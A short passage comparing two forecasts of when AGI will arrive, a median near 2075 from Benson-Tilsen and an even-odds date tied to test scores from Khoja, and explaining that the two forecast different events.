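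In 2023 Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10%, with a median of about 2075, and stressed that these were very rough guesses. He later wrote that his views were basically the same. His median is nearly 50 years after the date by which Khoja gives even odds, but they are forecasting different events. Khoja is predicting a score on tests of what educated adults can do, while Benson-Tilsen means a system that can transform the world as humanity has, by discovering how to make discoveries. A model could score 95% in 2028 and still lack that ability, in which case both forecasts could prove reasonable.
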